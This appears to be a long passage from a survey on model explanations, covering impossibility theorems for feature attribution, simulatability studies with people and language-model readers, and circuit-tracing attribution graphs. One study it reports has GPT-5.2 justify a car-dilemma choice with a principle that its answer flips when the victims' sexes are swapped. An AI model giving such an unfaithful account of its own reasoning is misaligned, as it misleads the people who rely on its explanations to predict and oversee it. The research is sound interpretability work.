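A measure of opacity can't replace attributions either. Suppose two banks each record whether applicants have missed a payment and whether their card use is high, and that the two answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. The first bank declines everyone who has missed a payment, and the second declines everyone with high card use. The two rules are equally long, need equally little computation and leave no uncertainty for a reader who sees the whole record. Both banks would decline an applicant with both problems, but attribution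 would assign the first bank's decision entirely to the missed payment and the second's entirely to high card use.

Several aggregates together can recover some of this. An auditor could measure how uncertain a reader remains in each of four cases, after seeing neither column, only the first, only the second, or both. Subtracting each figure from the one for neither column would give the whole information game, and the game's Shapley values would show which column each bank relies on. But the number of measurements doubles with each extra column. The Shapley values are also averages over all applicants, so if a model treats applicants differently, they would not explain any one applicant's rejection.

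## What attributions let a reader predict

Attributions may help people predict a model's behaviour even if they cannot measure its opacity. A declined applicant who learns that card use received an attribution of 1.2 will want to know whether paying down the card would lower the score. The bank's risk staff will want to know how the model will treat the next applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for neural networks and other flexible models, an applicant who has the attribution may do no better than guessing. To study the staff's question, other researchers have given explanations to people or language models and measured whether their predictions improve.

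### Questions about small changes

The theorem is about what happens to the output when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. The applicant is asking about this kind of change, and so is a hospital that wants to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to a watermark in the corner of the image.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as somebody running a statistical test. The reader looks at the credits and chooses between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with card use near the applicant's value, or that it falls. Two probabilities measure how well this works:

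- Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the hypothesis "rises" when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that the reader rejects "rises" when "falls" is true.

Each is the probability for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. A reader who ignores the attribution and rejects "rises" with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ, so for guessing the two always sum to 1. The theorem states that for any complete and linear attribution method, and any way of reading its credits,

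specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Linearity here means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, at least part of the baseline must lie outside the range in question. If the applicant uses 90 percent of the limit and asks about values from 85 to 95 percent, a baseline of 30 percent qualifies. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with a piecewise linear function outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

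### Models that share an attribution

The proof constructs models that behave differently near the input but have the same credits. Here are four models in which the score depends only on card use and follows straight lines between the values shown:

| Model | Score at 30% | Score at 85% | Score at 90% | Score at 95% | Credit to card use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
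| B | 0.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0 |

With a baseline of 30 percent, completeness and linearity imply that the credit for card use equals the score at 90 percent minus the score at 30 percent. Models A, B and C therefore have identical attributions. But if the applicant reduced card use from 90 to 85 percent, the score would fall in A, rise in B and stay the same in C. Model D is identical to A near the applicant, but card use gets no credit in D.

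A reader who sees a credit of 1.2 must reject "rises" with the same probability p for A and B. The score rises in A, so specificity is at most 1 − p. It falls in B, so sensitivity is at most p. Their sum is therefore at most 1, which is the theorem.

The general proof works the same way for any local behaviour and any attribution. It keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it elsewhere until the average output over the baseline produces the desired attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues add that for any local difference a reader wants to detect, some models differ in exactly that way but have the same attribution.

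### Gradients, polynomials and trained networks

The theorem does not cover the gradient, which isn't complete and uses no baseline. At 90 percent, the gradients of A, B, C and D are 2, −2, 0 and 2, which correctly describe small changes in every case. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough changes, a test based on the gradient can determine with a specificity and sensitivity of 1 whether the output is sensitive to a feature. Complete and linear methods can fail at this task however small the changes are, because their credits still depend on a distant baseline.

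How small the changes must be depends on the model, since a network's output can be flat at the input and climb steeply just beyond it. No single distance works for every differentiable model, although the proposition as worded implies that one does. If the models' curvature has an upper limit K, any distance below ε/(2K) is small enough for all of them, where ε is the rate of change that the reader wants to detect.

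A worst-case theorem might depend on contrived models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often the credit and the slope differ in sign for very simple models. They take f(x) = axⁿ − x, draw a from a standard normal distribution, and compare the two signs at x = 1. The signs differ with a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. For example, if n is 2 and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the credit is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. The signs then differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31 percent of the time.

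These bounds hold when the baseline values average zero, but the proposition omits this condition and requires only that the average of Xⁿ over the baseline be between ½ and 1. A single baseline of 0.8 meets that requirement for n = 2, yet the signs then differ only about 2 percent of the time. A baseline close to the input makes the credit behave more like a gradient.

The experiments used networks trained in the ordinary way on eight datasets, five of them tables (wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and abalone) and three of them collections of small images. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. They then checked whether a high credit predicted that raising the feature would raise the output, and whether a credit large in magnitude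 predicted that the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. They repeated both checks with 40 cutoffs.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method was clearly better than guessing on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so a gradient stays informative over a wider range.

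A reader who can run the model does not need an attribution to find out whether small changes to a few features can affect the output. Suppose the output never changes faster than the features do, and an auditor wants to know whether changes of up to 5 percent in ten watermark pixels can move the output by more than 1 percent. About 20,000 random trials would give a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity above 90 percent. A dozen trials would be enough for a single pixel, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together.

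### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that satisfying its two axioms doesn't help to answer these questions. Readers often mistake it for a proof that no attribution method can satisfy some set of axioms, but integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both axioms in the theorem.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rely on different correlated features, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete. In the earlier example of a table that lists missed payments twice, one trained model might use the first copy and an equally accurate one the second. Faithful rankings for the two models must put the copies in opposite orders. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can be faithful only if it leaves the copies unranked. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem instead limits the usefulness of existing methods.

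The main reply to Bilodeau and colleagues is that their guarantee is about the worst case. Specificity and sensitivity each describe the least favourable model, and a bank's model may be nothing like B. The theorem therefore implies that a reader of attributions needs some other reason to think the model is well behaved, not that the reader is right only half the time. The experiments suggest that ordinary training does not always provide such a reason.

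Linear models escape the theorem because their slopes do not change away from the input, so their attributions reveal the exact slopes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that it is unsurprising if linear summaries fail for highly nonlinear models. It also proves that attributions to single features fail even for simple functions of one group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for attributions to groups. But the objection understates the theorem, which requires a rich class of models, while the models for which attributions fail can be as simple as A and B.

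Another reply is that the questions are about sensitivity, while SHAP and integrated gradients measure contribution. A credit of 1.2 correctly describes the rise from 30 to 90 percent in models A, B and C. This is a fair defence of the methods, but not of how people use them. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit. Model D shows why this conclusion does not follow.

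The theorem also covers only one attribution at a time. With attributions for applicants at 85 and 95 percent as well, a reader could tell A from B, since card use would get 1.1 and 1.3 in A but 1.3 and 1.1 in B. But the reader could also tell them apart from the scores alone. Experiments would have to show what a reader learns from many attributions that can't already be learned from the outputs.

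### Early tests with people

In simulatability experiments, a reader predicts a real model's outputs with and without explanations. The improvement in accuracy roughly corresponds to I(e; ŷ | u), Jung and Nardelli's measure of an explanation's value in bits.

In some early experiments, people saw the explanation of the very prediction they had to guess. LIME reports the model's predicted probability, so this gave away the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, separated the explained examples from the test examples. They collected 2,166 predictions from undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year. The experiment had two kinds of test:

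- In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
- In the counterfactual test, participants saw an input and the network's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They did this first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

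The network was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed by working out the correct answer themselves.

LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, from an average of about 71 percent, but on the film reviews by only 1.0 point. None of the four other methods clearly helped on either dataset when the two tests were pooled, though the confidence intervals were wide enough that these methods could have had real benefits. The result for LIME is weaker evidence than it looks, because with ten combinations of method and dataset, chance alone would produce at least one result this significant about 13 percent of the time.

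Changing three words in one film review switched a network's classification from positive to negative. LIME had listed all three words, but with weights below 0.04 against a starting value of 0.91, so a reader of the explanation had no reason to expect that changing them would matter.

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the network gave its output, and found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites an earlier finding that heatmaps did not help people predict a network's answers to questions about pictures.

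Later studies used language models as the readers, which made much larger tests practical. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to predict how likely two small language models were to answer yes to questions about subjects such as hiring and moral dilemmas. The prompt for each test question included the ten most similar training questions with the small model's answers and, in some conditions, an explanation of each answer. The explanations included integrated gradients and attention weights put into words. Across 9,000 test questions per model, no type of explanation led to better predictions on average than providing no explanation.

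### Normalized Simulatability Gain

The same gain in accuracy is more impressive when there is little room for improvement. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise a reader's accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is 0.09/0.30, or 30 percent. A value of 100 percent means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanations lowered the reader's accuracy.

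Mayne and colleagues applied this measure to language models' explanations of their own answers. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes-or-no questions built from seven datasets. In one task, a model reads a patient's details and says whether the patient has heart disease. A second model sees the answer and predicts what the first will say about another real patient who differs in at most two details. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The study used 7,000 such pairs and five predicting models.

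Explanations raised prediction accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to an NSG of 11 to 37 percent. The benefit ranged from 6 percent on dilemmas about self-driving cars to 43 percent on diabetes. The benefit fell short of 100 percent partly because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, a predictor that knew the most likely answer to every question would have reached only 78 percent, and the measured figure was 36 percent.

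In 5 to 15 percent of cases, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. These misleading cases did not cluster around the features that influenced answers most. For breast cancer, they were most common when the two patients differed in radiation therapy. The tumour's degree of malignancy was the most influential feature, but a difference in it did not make misleading cases more likely.

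A plausible explanation might help a reader predict a model's behavior even if a different model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
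| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped predictors more than the substitutes did in every family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the substitutes provided 88 to 95 percent of the benefit, so most of what the predictors learned was how a capable model would reason about such a case. Only a small part was specific to the model they were predicting.

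Training can make self-explanations more predictive. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to state rules for when it refuses requests and rewarded it for rules that matched its actual responses. On requests outside the training set, another model's predictions of refusals improved from 36 to 92 percent. An attribution method cannot improve this way without changing its definition of credit.

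### Attributions compared with written reasoning

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested attributions and self-explanations in the same way. Three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of the original answer. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions.

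The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the text and measures how the answer changes. In one version, a fixed template named the sentence or word with the most credit. In another, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the attribution as fluent prose. The self-explanations were either the reasoning a model wrote before answering or a justification of its answer. The table shows the change in the percentage of answers that GPT-5-mini predicted exactly.

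| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-credited sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Highest-credited word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten as prose | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Justification of the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Reasoning written before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Attributions can therefore help a reader considerably, but the choice between words and sentences matters as much as the choice between attributions and rationales. Naming a sentence helped far more than the models' own rationales did, but naming a word did not help. Naming three sentences instead of one raised the average gain from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Rewriting the attribution made it easier to read but removed most of its value.

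Written reasoning can contain facts that help predict any competent model, which qualifies its lead. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about the two other models by 18.2 points on average, nearly as much as the 20.3 points from those models' own reasoning. In one successful case that Hong and Roth describe, the follow-up question asked when an Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning stated that the passage did not mention such an office, which nearly gave the predictor the answer.

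Hong and Roth also trained smaller models to imitate the original models' answers, with or without explanations in the training data. Only written reasoning consistently helped. The gains from attributions in the table did not reliably carry over to this test, so an attribution that helps a reader with one prediction may not teach the reader much about the model in general.

### People and model judges

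These experiments would provide little evidence about human understanding if language models used explanations differently from people. Earlier in 2026, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared people and language models directly. In the study, 28 people saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up, first without seeing GPT-4's explanation and then with it. The researchers created the follow-up questions in seven ways, for example by replacing a key term or adding a relevant fact.

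People's accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or by about 15 correct answers in 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Accuracy improved by at most 6 points on any type of follow-up question, and it fell by 2 points on one type. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain this small could easily be due to chance, and the effect on confidence was clearer. Some participants' comments suggest how explanations can do harm. One participant changed a correct prediction after reading a persuasive detail that was irrelevant to GPT-4's answer to the follow-up.

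Two language models also acted as judges, predicting the answers of GPT-4 and two other models. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. Part of this gain may come from more frequent guessing, since judges could abstain when they had too little information to infer an answer. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, and random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. A large gain for a model judge is therefore poor evidence that people would benefit.

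### Predicting without the explanation

Language models used as readers can also ignore explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models as simulators, which try to reproduce the outputs of another model, in this case a classifier of news articles, film reviews, short biographies or emotional messages. The simulators saw examples of a classifier's outputs with one of three kinds of explanation: attributions from LIME, written rationales, or descriptions of concepts found inside the classifier. They then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts.

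The classifier was right on half of the new texts, so a simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50 percent. But on several datasets, simulators scored over 70 percent when given only the task and the names of the classes. They must have matched at least 40 percent of the classifier's errors, probably because the same texts were difficult for both the simulators and the classifier.

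Explanations improved predictions only a little. With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the improvements from attributions and concepts were statistically significant but small compared with the variation between test settings. A poor explanation could also do as well as a good one. One method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another used words such as "professor" and "faculty" and presented the concept as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 71.2 percent on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

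A control group without explanations shows how much the explanations changed the predictions, but not why a change was small. The explanations may have contained little information, or the simulator may not have used it. A simulator's failure to use the explanations may also account for the negative result of Mills and colleagues, although they chose questions without objectively correct answers partly to prevent such shortcuts. Poché and colleagues tested only simulators that had up to 15 billion parameters and did not write out their reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

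Hiding the class names creates a different shortcut. If "surgeon" becomes "Class 0", a simulator has to work out what the label stands for, and an explanation can reveal this. Poché and colleagues added an explanation that named the class the classifier had chosen but deliberately gave no information about how it chose. This explanation scored higher than every real concept method. They recommend using such an explanation as a control, including more of the classifier's errors as test cases, and choosing tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve alone. Explanations helped most clearly in telling apart similar emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulators' own knowledge helped least.

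## Attribution graphs and the share they leave unexplained

Some methods assign credit for one output and also give a figure for how much of the computation that credit leaves out. If that figure were a sound measure of opacity, one procedure could serve both the declined applicant and the bank's risk staff. The best-known such procedure is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025).

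### Replacing part of the network

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, a running list of numbers for each position. The MLPs are hard to trace because they are nonlinear and because one neuron often responds to several unrelated ideas. Circuit tracing gets around both problems in five steps:

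1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose units are rarely active. Each unit reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Training rewards accurate copies of the MLP outputs and penalises activity.
2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs.
3. They run the original model on one prompt and freeze its attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.
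4. At every layer and position, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. Each of these corrections is an error node.
5. They calculate the direct effect of every token, active unit and error node on each later unit and on the logit of the next token. They then discard the nodes and connections with little influence.

Ameisen and colleagues call the transcoder's units features, but these units are inside the network, unlike the pixels and words of an ordinary attribution.

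With attention frozen, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers lie between one unit and the next. The direct effect is therefore

effect of s on t = (activation of s) × w(s, t),

where the weight w(s, t) is constant for that prompt. The effects on a unit sum to its total input, and the unit's own threshold is the only nonlinearity left. Thanks to the error nodes, the rebuilt model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for the prompt in question, because the corrections are specific to it.

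The result is an attribution graph. In one example, an 18-layer research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Units for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed units that promote each initial in the right position, and those feed the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed had also attributed an output to units inside a network, but it was the output of a separate probe instead of the model's next token.

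### A small graph by hand

Suppose a language model reads a loan file and its next word is "declined". Its graph has one token, "missed", two units and two error nodes:

| Node | Direct effects on it | Share not from error nodes | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-payment unit | +2 from "missed" | 1 | 0.6 |
| Rejection unit | +3 from the late-payment unit, −1 from the layer 1 error | 0.75 | 0.8 |
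| Logit of "declined" | +4 from the rejection unit, +1 from the layer 2 error | 0.8 | 1 |

Ameisen and colleagues summarise such graphs with two scores, and Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write out the formulas. Both scores ignore the signs of the effects and turn each node's inputs into shares:

share of u in v = |effect of u on v| / Σ |effects on v|.

The influence of a node on the output is the product of the shares along a path to the logit, summed over all paths. If A is the matrix of shares, then all the influences are in

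B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

The rejection unit supplies 4/5 of the logit's input, so its influence is 0.8. The late-payment unit has an influence of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, and so does "missed", its only input. The layer 1 error has 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the layer 2 error has 0.2. Every path starts at a token or an error node, so the influences of those three sum to 1. The scores are:

replacement score = total influence of the tokens

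completeness score = Σ (influence of v × share of v's input not from error nodes) / Σ (influence of v).

The sums in the second formula cover the units and the logit, which has a weight of 1. In this graph the replacement score is 0.6, and the completeness score is (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) = 0.83. Completeness is higher because it gives partial credit to a node with some input from errors, while replacement counts only paths that run from a token to the output.

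The completeness score differs from the completeness property of integrated gradients. The signed effects on the logit add up to its full value, 4 + 1 = 5, because the error nodes supply whatever is missing. The effects in every unpruned attribution graph add up this way, whether its completeness score is 0.1 or 0.9.

Ignoring signs can also inflate the scores. Suppose the graph had two more units, both driven only by "missed", one raising the logit by 10 and the other lowering it by 10. The logit would still be 5 and the errors would contribute as much as before, but the replacement score would rise from 0.6 to 0.92.

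### Scores in practice

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for the 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model at the time. These are the figures for the largest ones:

| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Units in the transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active units per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When they also ran the 18-layer model with the transcoder but without error nodes or frozen attention, it chose the same next token as the original on 50 percent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, so easy cases did not raise the figure. Errors also compound from layer to layer, so a reconstruction error of 11.5 percent can change this many predictions.

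The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone". The attribution graph for this completion had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. A graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer had scores of 0.37 and 0.78. Error nodes thus accounted for 39 percent of the influence in the first graph and 63 percent in the second, although the model, prompt and output were the same.

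Zhuo and colleagues compared four cross-layer transcoders for the open model Qwen3-8B. The transcoders differed in how they choose the active units. Each transcoder's scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

| Rule for choosing active units | Active units per token | Reconstruction error | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A learned threshold for each unit | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
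| The 10 strongest in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| The strongest across a batch of tokens | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| The 360 strongest across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last rule, which Zhuo and colleagues proposed, did best because it moves units to the middle layers, which are the hardest to reproduce. The first rule had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. They attribute this to its larger number of active units, which gives influence more paths that avoid the error nodes.

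A replacement model that imitates the original more closely does not always have a lower error share. In *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with researchers from several laboratories, trained transcoders for GPT-2 further so that the replacement model's predictions would match the original's. The divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705, which means the error share rose.

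*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. These scores don't show that the two models are less opaque than Qwen3-8B, because the transcoders and prompts differed. The prompt alone can make a large difference. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found that both scores rose with the length of a conversation, for reasons that are still unclear. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request written in scrambled letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led the model to refuse.

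### What counts as explained

Neither score measures whether people can understand the units. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that the original MLPs have a replacement score of 1.0 if their own neurons serve as the units. A researcher could therefore get a perfect score without changing the network, because there would be nothing to correct. A high score is informative only if few units are active and people can interpret them.

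The units can also depend on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of single-layer transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. When each transcoder had about 32,000 units, 9,800 units in one had a close match in the other. With a million units each, only 22,000 did, and these accounted for 14 percent of activations. Two researchers could therefore trace the same output to largely different units, even if their error shares were similar.

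People can also mislabel a unit that counts as explained in the scores. Ameisen and colleagues first thought one unit represented sums ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could check every two-digit addition. No one can check every relevant input for a unit that seems to represent harmful requests.

Readers also see much less than the full graph. If discarded nodes count as errors, the completeness score for one acronym prompt fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. Neuronpedia, a website where users can generate attribution graphs, provides a stricter version of the scores. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes this version as giving credit only to units in a labelled group. It comes closer to measuring what a reader has understood, though the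 labels may still be wrong.

Even a path without errors may not be the one the model used. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a small logical model whose workings were known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs, and the penalty on activity favored this replacement. Ameisen and colleagues saw a possible case in a real model, on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Separate transcoders for each layer showed a chain of seven Copenhagen units, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into units in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but may hide steps the model takes.

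They therefore tested the graphs by intervening on the 18-layer model. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one unit on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first unit off. When they disturbed the original and the rebuilt model in the same way, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The error share does not include these discrepancies, because it describes the undisturbed run, on which the two models match by construction. It also doesn't guarantee anything about other inputs, unlike the proofs that Gross and colleagues used to measure unexplained dimensionality.

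### Why the model looked there

Freezing attention also leaves out why the model attends to particular tokens. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph traced this to the earlier "Sally" but did not show why the model had attended to it. This omission lowers neither score, since both treat the attention patterns as given. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded prompts in which the next token had already appeared, so their averages do not cover this kind of copying.

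Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to attention. An attention head scores each pair of positions by combining their residual streams, x and y, as xᵀWy, where W is a fixed matrix. If each stream is a sum of active units with activations a and b and directions u and v, plus a constant and an error, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(uᵢᵀWvⱼ) + terms with constants and errors.

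Each pair of units gets a share of the score. With 100 active units at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues also record how much each head contributes to each connection in the graph.

In the "Sally" example, the relevant heads attended to names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the units for such names at "Sally", Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead. In another example, Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both answers depended on similar units at the word "banana", but different heads carried the information. Graphs that left out the heads did not clearly explain why the answers were opposite. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

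To follow individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. They had tried two alternatives, but errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the attributions. Error nodes still obscured part of the graph for a multiple-choice example about the end of the Second World War. The graph showed that Haiku had marked 1945 as the correct answer and used this to choose option B, but not how it had connected the year with the question.

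Other researchers change the attention layers themselves. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) trains a sparse replacement for these layers, and Neuronpedia now offers graphs with such attention units for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead retrains GPT-2 to attend to fewer positions, which makes the modified model easier to trace but not the original. After retraining, explaining 90 percent of the average connection took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads.

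Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, do not need a replacement model. They split the input to an attention head into signals from earlier parts of the network, rank these with integrated gradients, and remove the strongest until the head stops attending to the chosen position. One language model then describes each signal, and another judges whether the description fits. By this test, 63 percent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 Small, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three. The test was lenient, since a description only had to fit strong examples of the signal significantly more often than random text. But unlike the replacement score, this share depends on whether a description fits.

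### One run and the whole model

An attribution graph can give more information about a single output than a list of token credits, because it includes intermediate steps and indicates how much is missing. It is less useful to a loan applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision, because a different file would produce different attention patterns and errors, and the graph holds both fixed. The graph also shows only active units by default. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has units for declining to answer, and that units for familiar names suppress them. An explanation of why the model answered a question has to include the suppressed units, but a researcher must already suspect their role to add them to the graph.

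The risk staff would need a figure that covers many files. They could average the error share over a sample, but Lindsey and colleagues compare each graph to a trace of one run. Such a trace might show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds any two numbers. The average would measure how well a transcoder reproduces the sampled runs. The 50 percent agreement on the next token is closer to what the staff need, because it tests predictions made without corrections from the original model. However, a computer running millions of units made those predictions, not a person who had read about the units.

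The earlier model that looks up each of 1,024 numbers in a random table shows that the two questions can have very different answers. A transcoder could reproduce it exactly with one unit per number and only one unit active at a time. Each unit would be easy to label, and with no errors, both scores would be 1. But a reader would still have to learn 1,024 answers to predict the model's outputs.
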